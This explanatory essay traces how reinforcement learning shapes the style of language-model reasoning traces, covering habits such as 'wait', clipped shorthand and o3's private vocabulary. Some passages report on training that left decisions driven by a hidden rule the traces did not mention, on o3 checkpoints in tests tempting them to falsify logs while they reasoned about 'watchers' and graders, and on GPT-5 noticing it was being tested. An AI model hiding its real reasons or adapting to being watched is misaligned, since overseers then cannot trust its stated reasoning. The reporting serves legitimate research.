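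Yu, Li and Wu (2026) make this distinction formally in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* and measure the part that concerns method. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six variants of reinforcement learning, sorted the correct solutions by strategy, and calculated the effective number of strategies before and after. In every trained model they could assess, that number fell, but only to between 84% and 99.9% of its original value. One variant drove the smaller model's entropy nearly to zero within a quarter of its training, and that model still kept 84%. The loss made it solve fewer problems; given 64 attempts at each, it found at least one correct answer for 86% of them, down from 93% before training.

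Yu and colleagues used one training run per setting and did not measure variety of wording directly, so we can only infer that wording accounts for much of the lost entropy. If so, it would help explain why entropy collapsed in all the runs by Cui and colleagues, while Karouzos and colleagues found that zero-RL only slightly reduced the variety of meaning in Olmo 3's final answers. A model can lose many ways of phrasing a step and still reach much the same range of answers.

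The choice of test questions probably matters too. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and entropy also fell on other kinds of prompts, but by less. So some of the uniformity carries over to tasks outside the training, which fits R1's habit of using mathematical reasoning to draw pictures with text characters.

### Which style wins

The formula starts from the old probabilities, so a model's earlier training should strongly influence which style takes over. Testing this properly requires control over that training, so Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, built small models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The pretraining data included three sets of solved mathematics problems in recognisably different formats. Two contained solutions in code, each written by a different language model, and the third contained solutions in ordinary prose.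 They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The models quickly settled on one format. In one run, the 150-million-parameter model began by writing 62% of its solutions in the first code format and 28% in the second. Within a single pass through the training problems, it had switched almost entirely to the second, which was more accurate. The same thing happens in the worked example, because a large enough advantage can overcome a low starting share.

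But reinforcement learning did not always settle on the more accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first code format in the pretraining data, the untrained model's mix of formats hardly changed, and the second format was still more accurate. This time reinforcement learning settled on the first, and the model ended up performing worse than in the other run. The billion-parameter model came to favour prose, which had been its rarest format at the start.

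*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the policy gradient can favour a worse answer even without sampling noise. The gradient multiplies each option's advantage (its reward minus the average reward) by its current probability, so a common option moves faster than a rare one with the same advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 20%, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.28, so the best response gets a push of 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, while the second-best gets 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124. The average reward rises throughout this phase, so a developer who watches only the score would see nothing wrong while the best response falls further behind the second-best.

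In *Echo Chamber*, solutions in the second code format begin with a docstring, a note in quotation marks that describes what the code does. Python accepts either single or double quotation marks there. A model trained only on that format used both at first, but settled on one kind as reinforcement learning went on. The choice cannot change what the program computes, so training fixed a detail that had no bearing on the reward.

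When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01, some of the prose solutions survived, and the model's accuracy was about the same. These are tiny models on easy problems, and a code format is much cruder than a voice. Even so, the experiments show an outcome-only reward selecting among styles that the model already had, and neither accuracy nor initial frequency reliably predicts which style will prevail.

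### Lucky words and leftovers

Training can also entrench a habit by chance, because it works from a limited number of attempts. A model might open its checks with "wait" half the time and "hmm" the other half, with no effect on success. Suppose eight attempts at a problem split four and four, and two succeed. If each opener has one success, the pushes on each add up to zero. But 43% of the time both successes share the same opener, which then gets a total push of +1 while the other gets −1.

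Over many problems these accidents mostly cancel, but they need not cancel completely, and each new batch comes from a policy already shifted by the last. An opener that becomes rare by chance also appears in fewer attempts, so it has fewer chances to recover. This is similar to genetic drift, in which a neutral variant of a gene can spread through a small population by luck. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a strong version for a simplified problem in which the model chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough updates, the policy ends up on a single option with probability 1. A KL penalty counteracts the drift by pulling the policy back towards its starting point.

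A common word such as "wait" turns up in thousands of attempts per batch, so the effect of luck on it should mostly average out. Luck seems a better explanation for rare phrases, or for habits confined to one kind of problem. If luck is the cause, repeated runs from the same starting model would sometimes settle on different habits.

Habits can also persist because they accompany something useful. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and then wears them to every big game. A model might reason well in a difficult attempt, then stumble and repeat a word, and still get the right answer. Training reinforces the stumble along with the good reasoning, so the model becomes more likely to stumble in a similar way when it reasons similarly. A habit that is reinforced this way without helping to cause the success is a spandrel.

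A whole trace can become a leftover in the same way. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. At first the model approved some Canadians by accident, with a trace about income or credit history. Training reinforced both the approvals and the traces, and the model eventually learned to respond to nationality whether or not the trace mentioned it. In a follow-up test, the trained model had to answer without writing a trace, and its decisions stayed mostly the same, with a small loss of accuracy.

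This pattern is called vestigial reasoning, after organs that a species keeps once they have lost their function. The trace remained because nothing in the reward penalized it. The example is useful because the task is simple enough for a model to do without any written working, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about hard mathematics. Researchers can test whether particular phrases help on harder problems by removing them, and a later section covers those tests.

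A clearer case comes from the full-scale training run of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model for programming. According to *CWM* (2025), gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can become more common again later, when some attempts that contain it happen to succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially in software engineering tasks, where one attempt can run to 128 rounds of commands and 131,000 tokens. Only the final state of the code earns a reward, so training reinforces gibberish in a successful attempt as much as the useful steps.

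Meta had also dropped the KL penalty, having found it unnecessary once another setting kept the entropy up. To control the gibberish, it discarded any attempt containing a token that was both rare in general and very improbable where it appeared, with a probability below about one in 950,000. After that, the gibberish stopped increasing. Meta gives no figures for how common it had become, and the explanation is the company's own interpretation of its runs. But the filter's success suggests that reinforcing lucky attempts was sustaining the gibberish.

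### Wording and values

None of this shows that a model with a narrower voice also has narrower aims. The rule acts on differences between successful and failed attempts, and attempts at an arithmetic problem seldom differ in ways that reveal a character's aims. Suppose 10% of a model's traces come from a spiteful character and 90% from a kind one, and both solve equations equally well. The exponential factor is then the same for both, so the spiteful share stays at 10% for any value of β. Both characters could still come to use "wait" more often, if the word goes with success for each of them.

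Values could narrow by the same route if they affected the score. A character that gives up easily would score worse on hard problems, and one willing to cheat might score better where the check is weak. Chance could also favour one character over another, as it can with openers. Because all the characters share one network, training on mathematics may also change how they behave elsewhere. The model in the loan study acquired a firm bias towards Canadians that its traces often did not mention, so a reader who relied on the wording would have missed a change in how it made decisions.

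## Does reinforcement learning invent habits such as "wait", or inherit them?

In January 2025, DeepSeek published part of a trace in which R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, worked on an equation with nested square roots. After some algebra the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and went back to the start of the problem. Its reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers and a required format. During training, its score on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports a sudden increase in the word "wait" and describes this as clear evidence of the model's "self-evolution".

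The story soon became a standard example of what reinforcement learning can do. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, describes a model that "spontaneously learns to pause". Its sample phrase, "Wait, let me reconsider...", is tidier than anything in the published trace. Marjanović and colleagues were more cautious and put "emergence" in quotation marks. But the general impression was that reinforcement learning must have taught the model to say "wait", since nobody else had.

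DeepSeek's evidence doesn't establish that reinforcement learning invented the habit. According to Kou and colleagues, the original counts didn't adjust for length, although the responses were getting longer. They also say reflective words became several times more frequent during the R1-Zero run, which implies that the model used some of them from the start. Earlier studies had found base models, including the one R1-Zero was trained from, reflecting on their own work. But those studies tracked whether models reconsidered their steps, which a model can do without writing "wait".

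### Where the word enters

In October 2026, Kou and colleagues traced "wait" through the training histories of open models. They tested 120 released or final models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, usually with two to eight attempts at each problem. They counted "wait" in every spelling and treated a model as lacking the word if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens.

The most telling runs are 18 zero-RL runs that started from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models in which "wait" was nearly absent. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Some of that gain comes from an unfamiliar prompt format that lowered the base model's score. In the runs that Kou and colleagues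 trained themselves, "hmm" and "hold on" did not become common in place of "wait" either. Nearly all the openers they counted as signs of a change of direction were "however".

Other routes gave very different results:

| How the model was trained | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
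| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B is the exception among the 14 fine-tuned models. It writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, while it opens sentences with "but" 98 times and with "perhaps" 28 times. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model picks up whichever openers appear in the traces it is trained on.

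These groups differ in more than their training route, so a comparison within one family is more convincing. Four well-known models were built from Qwen2.5-32B, which almost never writes "wait". Two of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B, had only reinforcement learning after the base model, and both write it less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. The other two write it often. The model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces uses it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B uses it 4.42 times. QwQ's reinforcement learning began from a "cold-start" checkpoint, which had already learned from example reasoning, though Alibaba has not released the examples. The models that write "wait" often are not consistently more accurate, since Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 91.4% and the model trained on R1's traces scored 89.5%.

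The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model began using "wait" frequently before any reinforcement learning. During ordinary pretraining, its checkpoints wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, when the developers added synthetic reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03, and 89% of the uses opened a sentence. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 35.7% over the same stage.

Some of the new uses of "wait" were not second thoughts. A panel of annotators judged 2 of 27 occurrences from before mid-training to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from after it. The timing also links the word only to a training stage, not to particular data within it. Mid-training changed much of the data at once, and nobody has removed the traces from Olmo 3's mix and retrained it to see whether "wait" would disappear.

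### The exception, and the problem of scale

One zero-RL model, General-Reasoner, did acquire the word. Its base, Qwen3-4B, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model writes it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often. Most of these uses are real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." With the same recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B reached only 0.04, just under the threshold. When Kou and colleagues trained their own model from Qwen3-4B, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and fell back to 0.03.

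They suspect that the habit was already latent in the base model, because Alibaba's description of Qwen3's pretraining mentions a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. This would fit how reinforcement learning works, since it can make a rare word common but can't reinforce a word the model never produces. At the base model's rate, 100 million sampled tokens would contain about 230 uses of "wait", enough to reinforce if they appeared in successful answers. But several other base models also wrote the word very occasionally, and it did not become more common during their training, so a trace of the habit is evidently not enough.

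The count of 17 in 18 excludes released models whose accuracy in Kou and colleagues' own tests fell below half of the published figure, or which often ran into the length limit. Kou and colleagues added this rule after seeing some models perform badly, but before testing those models again. Without the rule, the count is 22 of 23, so the proportion hardly changes.

The size of the models is a more important limitation. The 18 reinforcement learning runs used models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and R1-Zero, which is far larger, was not among them. All the runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems in English. Most were done only once, so the reported margins cover random variation in sampling answers from a trained model, but not variation from training it again.

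One experiment gives some reason to think that larger models behave differently. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model. The resulting traces included "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here", a decision to "wing it" on an answer the model could not justify, and a step headed "Genius Idea". The same team had needed a hand-designed reward to get organised, self-checking traces from a 104-billion-parameter model, but the larger model produced them without that reward.

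The wording, at least, looks more inherited than invented. Tang and colleagues suggest that the slang comes from internet forums in the pretraining data. In another trace, the model writes that it is "Looking up similar problems", as a person on a forum might well do, although the training they describe involved no search tool. But as Kou and colleagues point out, Tang and colleagues do not report how often the base model wrote "wait", so the experiment cannot settle whether training created the habit at this scale. Tang and colleagues also designed their training method to amplify low-probability tokens in successful attempts, so it favours unlikely words more than most methods do. It might therefore make a base model's rare "wait" more frequent where a gentler method would not.

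### What happens to an inherited "wait"

If a model already writes "wait", reinforcement learning can do almost anything to it. The rates below are from Kou and colleagues, per 1,000 tokens:

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B base | The Allen Institute's zero-RL | 4.9 | 12.4, after a peak of 17.0 |
| MiMo-7B base (Xiaomi) | Xiaomi's zero-RL | 4.95 | 6.62 |
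| Olmo 3 7B base | Kou and colleagues' own recipe, 400 steps | 4.9 | about 4.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, after imitation and preference tuning | The Allen Institute's | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a planted "wait" | Kou and colleagues' own recipe, 400 steps | 7.5 | 0 |

The first and third rows start from the same model. By step 400, the Allen Institute's run had raised the word's rate to 1.58 times its starting value, while the other recipe had lowered it to 0.81 times. The second recipe had no KL penalty, so leaving out the penalty is not enough to make a marker spread. The result for a version with a small penalty was unclear: the ratio was 0.97 over all responses and 1.13 over those that finished. Kou and colleagues have not identified which part of the Allen Institute's recipe makes the word more frequent.

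Researchers deliberately planted "wait" in a small model by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". They then applied reinforcement learning, predicting that the word would spread. It disappeared, with no occurrences in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The neutral opener "Next," became almost five times as common in the same runs. When the researchers planted "Next," instead, 12% of it survived.

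Kou and colleagues concluded that this recipe selects against the marker itself, after testing whether the word disappeared only because responses got shorter. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the token limit and earned no reward, so training might have shortened the responses and removed the word as a side effect. They repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072 and counted only responses that finished, and the word still disappeared. They do not explain why. A word learned as a stylistic habit from 512 short traces may often not help solve the problem. It would then appear more often in failures than in successes, and ordinary credit assignment would remove it.

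In the Allen Institute's zero-RL run, "wait" changed in form as well as frequency. At the start, 88.9% of uses had the standard spelling "Wait," with a capital and a comma. By the end the share was 37.5%, as the model moved to phrases like "Wait no" and "Wait let me". Most of that drop came between steps 1,000 and 1,900. Sentences beginning with "wait" shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, and runs such as "Wait, wait" almost doubled as a share of uses. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final model wrote it 36 times, in traces of broadly similar length.

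Historical linguists see something similar when an ordinary word becomes a grammatical marker, as "going to" did when it came to mark the future. Such words become more frequent, settle into a fixed position and lose some of their substance. Kou and colleagues took six predictions from this theory before their main experiments. Three failed, one test was inconclusive, and they did not run the other two. For instance, the position of "wait" was already fixed, with about 89% of uses at the start of a sentence both before and after reinforcement learning. The comma also came back in the Think model, where reinforcement learning followed imitation and preference tuning. The share of the standard spelling rose from 55.0% to 78.2%.

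So the loss of the comma is specific to one training run. Even in that run, how often the model writes "wait" depends heavily on the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour its likeliest tokens. When Kou and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.6, the final model's rate jumped to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, or about one token in 13, while the base model's rate stayed at 5.1. At the lower temperature, 29% of the final model's responses ran to the length limit, so it was probably getting stuck in loops.

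How often a model writes "wait" also depends on the prompt. On grade-school word problems, the zero-RL model's rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens over training. On university-level science questions preceded by five worked examples, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.22. The model seems to have copied the style of the examples. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces followed them less closely, writing "wait" 4.10 times per 1,000 tokens after the same five examples. A habit learned by imitation may therefore hold across situations better than one picked up in mid-training and strengthened by reinforcement learning, though two models are too few to be sure.

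### Whether "wait" still signals an error

If a model uses a word three times as often, each use might mean less. Kou and colleagues tested this by copying the opening steps of a solution and adding one arithmetic mistake to the copy. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a marker appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate is the share of faulty openings followed by a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for correct openings.

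From these they calculated two numbers, with formulas that psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the word is just as common after correct steps as after mistakes, and it grows as the gap between the two rates widens. The criterion, c, describes how readily the model uses the word after either kind of step. It is high when the word is rare and negative when it is common.

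For "wait" alone, in the Allen Institute's zero-RL run, the results were:

| | After a mistake | After correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

For the base model, z is −0.073 for the hit rate and −0.845 for the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the difference between them, 0.77, and the criterion is half their sum with the sign reversed, 0.46. When Kou and colleagues counted any marker, including "hmm" and "actually", sensitivity rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and the criterion fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

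They had predicted that "wait" would lose its connection with mistakes, but the connection grew slightly stronger. By the end of training, the model wrote "wait" more often, and each "wait" was slightly better evidence of a mistake. The word was 2.4 times as likely after a mistake as after a correct step in the base model, and 2.9 times as likely at the end of training. This result covers only planted arithmetic mistakes, which are among the easiest to notice.

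Reinforcement learning after imitation training hardly changed the criterion for saying "wait". It moved from −0.14 to −0.19 in the 7-billion-parameter Think model and slightly the other way in the 32-billion-parameter version. Reading "wait" as a sign of doubt therefore requires measuring what it means in that particular model.

It is less clear whether the model also corrects itself more often. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences without knowing which checkpoint had written them. After weighting, 1.3% of the base model's sentences were revisions, compared with 15.9% late in training. The sample is small, and the second figure could be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning made the model revise more often, even though the word "wait" came from the base model. That would make DeepSeek's claim about R1-Zero partly right.

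Language models make poor judges of this. Given the same sentences, one judge model found that revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labeled many sentences in the base model's text as revisions when the annotators did not. A second judge model agreed with the annotators. Unreliable judging also undermined an experiment in which Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after a correct step. By the first judge's labels, the final model then revised the step 20.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% after "Next,". But when people checked those labels, they found that the judge had caught only about a quarter of the revisions they saw. An automatic measure of changed values was also unreliable, and Kou and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

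### Training on conversation

Mathematics problems show only a narrow range of a model's voice. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used reinforcement learning to train small models on about 7,500 requests like those people send to chatbots. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored only the final response, not the trace. Most of the small models had first learned to write traces by imitating about 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's real reasoning was hidden, so the researchers asked it to write a simulated trace before each answer.

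They then compared the traces of their best model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini listed the traits of each trace, looked for differences that recurred across batches of prompts, and judged which version showed each trait more on 1,024 requests. After imitation alone, the model usually planned a response from the top down, in sections and subsections, and then worked through a checklist. After reinforcement learning, it tended to list the user's constraints first, group its ideas into themes and settle the details last. It also went back to improve earlier parts of the plan, whereas the imitation-only version mostly moved straight ahead.

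So reinforcement learning can change how a model organises its thinking, even without rewarding the trace. The new style was not the "wait" and "hmm" of the R1 family, which fits the idea that those words come from particular training texts rather than being a universal feature of reasoning. But the comparison rests on one model's labels of another model's writing, the sort of evidence that misled one of the judges in the study of "wait". Bhaskar and colleagues also say they cannot tell how much the training amplified existing traits and how much it taught new ones.

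A side experiment shows how quickly reinforcement learning can amplify a word that the reward favours. Researchers gave a model that wrote reasoning traces a fixed bonus whenever its response contained "absolutely". The share of responses containing the word rose from 1% at the start to 15% after 40 training steps and 96% after 70. The reward in mathematics never favours "wait" so directly, and training there accordingly has mixed effects on how often the word appears.

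### How one model's manner reaches others

Models from different laboratories might sound alike partly because they learned from the same teacher model. Developers can train on a teacher's reasoning traces during fine-tuning or mid-training, as the Allen Institute did. Traces on the web may also end up in the next model's pretraining data without anyone intending it.

R1 is an obvious source, and DeepSeek partly chose its voice. The company found R1-Zero hard to read and prone to mixing English with Chinese, so for R1 it collected thousands of examples with what *DeepSeek-R1* describes as a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process". It trained a model to imitate those examples, then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also released several smaller models trained on R1's output, so anyone could soon build on a model with its voice.

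Developers have good reason to reuse traces. Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model scored 86.2% on the 2024 AIME after imitating the trillion-parameter model's traces, but 71.2% after a long run of zero-RL of its own. They also trained two models from other companies, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 100,000 of these traces, and both beat versions trained on 800,000 of R1's. Tang and colleagues did not measure how these two models wrote, but imitation trains a model on every word of a trace, including habitual ones such as "wait".

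Kou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that such habits transfer. They began with a model that almost never wrote "wait". After it had learned from 64 traces containing "Wait,", it used the word 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens, and after 512 traces, 7.52 times. When they deleted the word from the same 512 traces, the rate stayed at 0.03. Including a word in a few hundred examples can therefore be enough to give a small model the habit of using it.

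The released models show the same thing on a larger scale, but under less controlled conditions. After training on R1's traces, a Qwen model used "wait" at a rate of 3.25 and a Llama model at 4.8, though the two come from different companies. When QwQ, the R1-trained Qwen model and Olmo 3's base use the word, they write it as "Wait,", with a capital and a comma, 87% to 90% of the time. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figure is between 0% and 10%, depending on how much effort users ask for, and the word itself is several times rarer. This would fit the first three models having a shared source that gpt-oss-120b lacks. But a capital and a comma are also normal punctuation, so the agreement among those three may mean little.

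Nobody outside the large companies can check whether their models have learned from one another, because the training data are private. Similarities between finished models, such as the hedges that Kimi-K3 shares with GPT-5.6 Sol, don't prove that one learned from the other, because similar training can also produce them. For example, Olmo 3's zero-RL model lost most of its commas during reinforcement learning, which made it more like gpt-oss in that one respect, although it had no new text to imitate.

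Base models without the habit are also getting harder to find. The base of Olmo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, wrote "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the finished models built on it never write it. All four Qwen3.5 bases that Kou and colleagues tested already write it, at rates from 0.93 to 1.96, and so do the bases of MiMo and of Hugging Face's SmolLM3. If a zero-RL run starts from a base that already writes "wait" and ends with a trace full of it, the result does not show that reinforcement learning would have produced the word on its own.

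## Why do some traces become clipped or use ordinary words in private senses?

Readers understand "wait" however often a model writes it, but other habits make a trace harder to follow. Some sentences lose their verbs and read like notes, and some use a familiar word in a way that fits none of its dictionary senses. These two habits probably have different causes, though people often take both as signs that models are abandoning English, and the clipping is much easier to explain.

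### Shorthand under a length penalty

DeepSeek V3.2 becomes terser the longer it works. In 2026, 1a3orn tested it on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, so the model had almost certainly never seen a particular one before. As the traces went on, the model dropped verbs such as "is" and the spaces after commas, writing a list as "1,2,3,4".

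DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for V3.2 included a length penalty, which slightly reduced the reward for longer traces because they cost more money to produce. This gave the model a reason to be brief, but it doesn't by itself show that the model was inventing a compressed code, or that more training would make such a code unreadable.

1a3orn found that V3.2's shorthand didn't save tokens. The model had abbreviated the animals' names, such as "Dg" for dog and "Fs" for fish, but "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. "Ct" and "Bd" use as many tokens as "Cat" and "Bird". A later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out. If the penalty had shaped this code, it should at least have saved tokens. 1a3orn's explanation is that the model imitates people who jot down a problem for themselves, since writing "Dg" does save effort with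 a pen.

The count covers only the abbreviations, though. Dropping "is" normally saves a token, so the clipped grammar may well shorten traces even where the abbreviations don't.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the penalty matters. Li, Duo and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, switched a length penalty on and off and looked at what happened to the prose. Their penalty applies only to problems that the model solves on every attempt. An attempt longer than the median for that problem loses

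penalty = (L − median) / (longest − median)

where L is its length in tokens. Suppose four attempts are all correct and take 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 tokens. The median is 1,400, so the attempts of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens keep their full reward of 1, the one of 1,600 drops to 0.67 and the one of 2,000 drops to 0. The average is 0.67, which gives advantages of +0.33, +0.33, 0 and −0.67, although all four answers were right. Whatever distinguishes the short attempts from the long ones becomes more likely, and a missing verb is one of those things.

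Li and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model they had first fine-tuned on published reasoning traces. Fifteen training steps with the penalty made its responses 21% shorter and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The traces became what they call "telegraphic", with phrases like "cosine even, sine odd". They then switched the penalty off and trained for accuracy alone for 145 more steps. The wording largely went back to ordinary sentences, but the responses stayed about 10% shorter than at the start. Repeating the cycle gave the same result. The word "but" also made up a smaller share of all tokens under the penalty and recovered afterwards. The description of the style comes from reading samples, so the size of the shift is unknown.

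A model could hardly invent a notation in fifteen training steps, so it must already have been able to write notes. This fits 1a3orn's account of V3.2 and the way reinforcement learning works. Reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already produces, so the shorthand comes from pretraining and the penalty makes it common. A style learned this way also spreads to other tasks. When Li and colleagues trained another model with a length penalty only on mathematics problems, its responses became 32% shorter on programming tasks and 23% shorter on a test of following instructions.

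In every run where the length penalty stayed on too long, performance eventually collapsed, and the model gave wrong answers immediately with no reasoning, rather than developing a private language.

Length penalties are now common. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes how DeepSeek V4 learned several reasoning modes, each with its own penalty, and the smaller one went to the most thorough mode. Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, receives an effort level between 0 and 1 with each prompt, and during training each token cost it more when the level was low. The company has not published the formula, but Raschka thinks it was roughly

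reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

where e is the effort level and λ(e) the price of a token at that level. If the penalty is what clips the prose, the traces of one such model should get terser as the requested effort falls. A terse manner can also arrive by imitation. NVIDIA taught Nemotron 3 Ultra its cheaper reasoning mode with traces that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had written.

### Two languages in one trace

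V3.2 sometimes drops a Chinese phrase into English reasoning, such as 至少 ("at least"), even though DeepSeek's training penalized mixing languages. 1a3orn thinks this also comes from the notes of bilingual people, and the best evidence is a spelling mistake. One trace contained 也不知到, a meaningless phrase one character away from 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The wrong character and the right one are both pronounced *dào*, and Chinese speakers usually type by entering the sound and choosing a character, so this is an easy typing mistake. Models don't type, so the model probably learned it from text that people had typed in a hurry.

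Bilingual notes may explain the occasional foreign phrase, but they don't obviously explain why the rate would jump between releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (the safety document released with the model) reports a finding by the safety organisation Apollo Research that about 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, some 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, and they were more frequent where the reasoning had degenerated into loops.

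DeepSeek tried to suppress language mixing in R1 with a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the intended language. In its own comparison, the reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks. This is only weak evidence that mixing languages helped the model, because such a reward also penalises harmless human shorthand, and any extra objective competes with the main one.

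### The vocabulary of o3

Clipped notes usually make sense once you put the missing words back, but the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 often doesn't, because it uses ordinary words in private senses.

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how this happened, based on tests from Apollo Research. The tests ran checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that built o3's abilities, before any safety training, on five scenarios that give a model some temptation to deceive. In one, the model records readings above a permitted limit and could falsify the log. The researchers tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Early in training o3 rarely used them. Later it used them more, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whatever might be monitoring or grading the model.

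This is semantic drift, a gradual change over training in what a word means when the model uses it. Part of the drift may only be a change of subject, since o3 also reasoned more about graders and monitors over the same period and so would use more of its words for them. But that doesn't explain why the model would use a word as odd as "aggregator" for a grader. The researchers found these terms only by reading large numbers of traces, because each one looks like normal English.

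GPT-5 also seems to use a proper name in a private sense. METR, a group that measures what models can do, reported that GPT-5 sometimes worked out that it was being tested but credited the test to another organisation, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI's researchers think this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to write "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing, much as people in Britain say "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner. In the five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared even more often than "OpenAI".

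Some of o3's other habits are ungrammatical. One trace describes using code as "parted of conversation" instead of "part of the conversation". Another has "Myself want to pass". Bronson Schoen, a co-author of OpenAI's account, thinks "Myself" often refers to the character who reasons in the trace, as distinct from ChatGPT, who talks to the user. nostalgebraist suspected the same at first but came to read it as interchangeable with "I" or "we". Only a few traces from this stage are public, so the question is open.

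Other words, such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade", seem to mean nothing in particular. They are easy to pick out by comparing the traces statistically with ordinary web text. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's traces on a set of science questions as in normal human writing, and 6,943 times as common in its traces on alignment puzzles. 1a3orn later suggested that published examples of o3's strangeness were perhaps one-in-a-thousand finds, but withdrew this when another participant in the discussion pointed to the counts.

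In one set of tests, the word "marinade" appeared 114 times, 100 of them in the exact phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The person who counted them took this as a sign that the words are more than filler, but a phrase that rigid could equally be a verbal tic.

A user of the forum LessWrong asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku and scattered words that o3 uses oddly, such as "disclaim", "marinade" and "illusions", through the request. o3 worked on the puzzle without commenting on them, but it did remark on the stray words when they were "glitch", "quantum" and "syntax" instead. The user guessed that o3's odd words act as padding, which nudges the model's internal state without meaning anything.

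The result is fragile. When a second tester sent the "glitch" version again, they found only a passing mention of wanting "a more glitchy feel". They also tried words such as "renounce" and "sauce", near-synonyms of o3's own, and o3 gave those only brief, garbled mentions. Neither tester reported repeated runs, and both saw summaries of the reasoning, which may have left things out.

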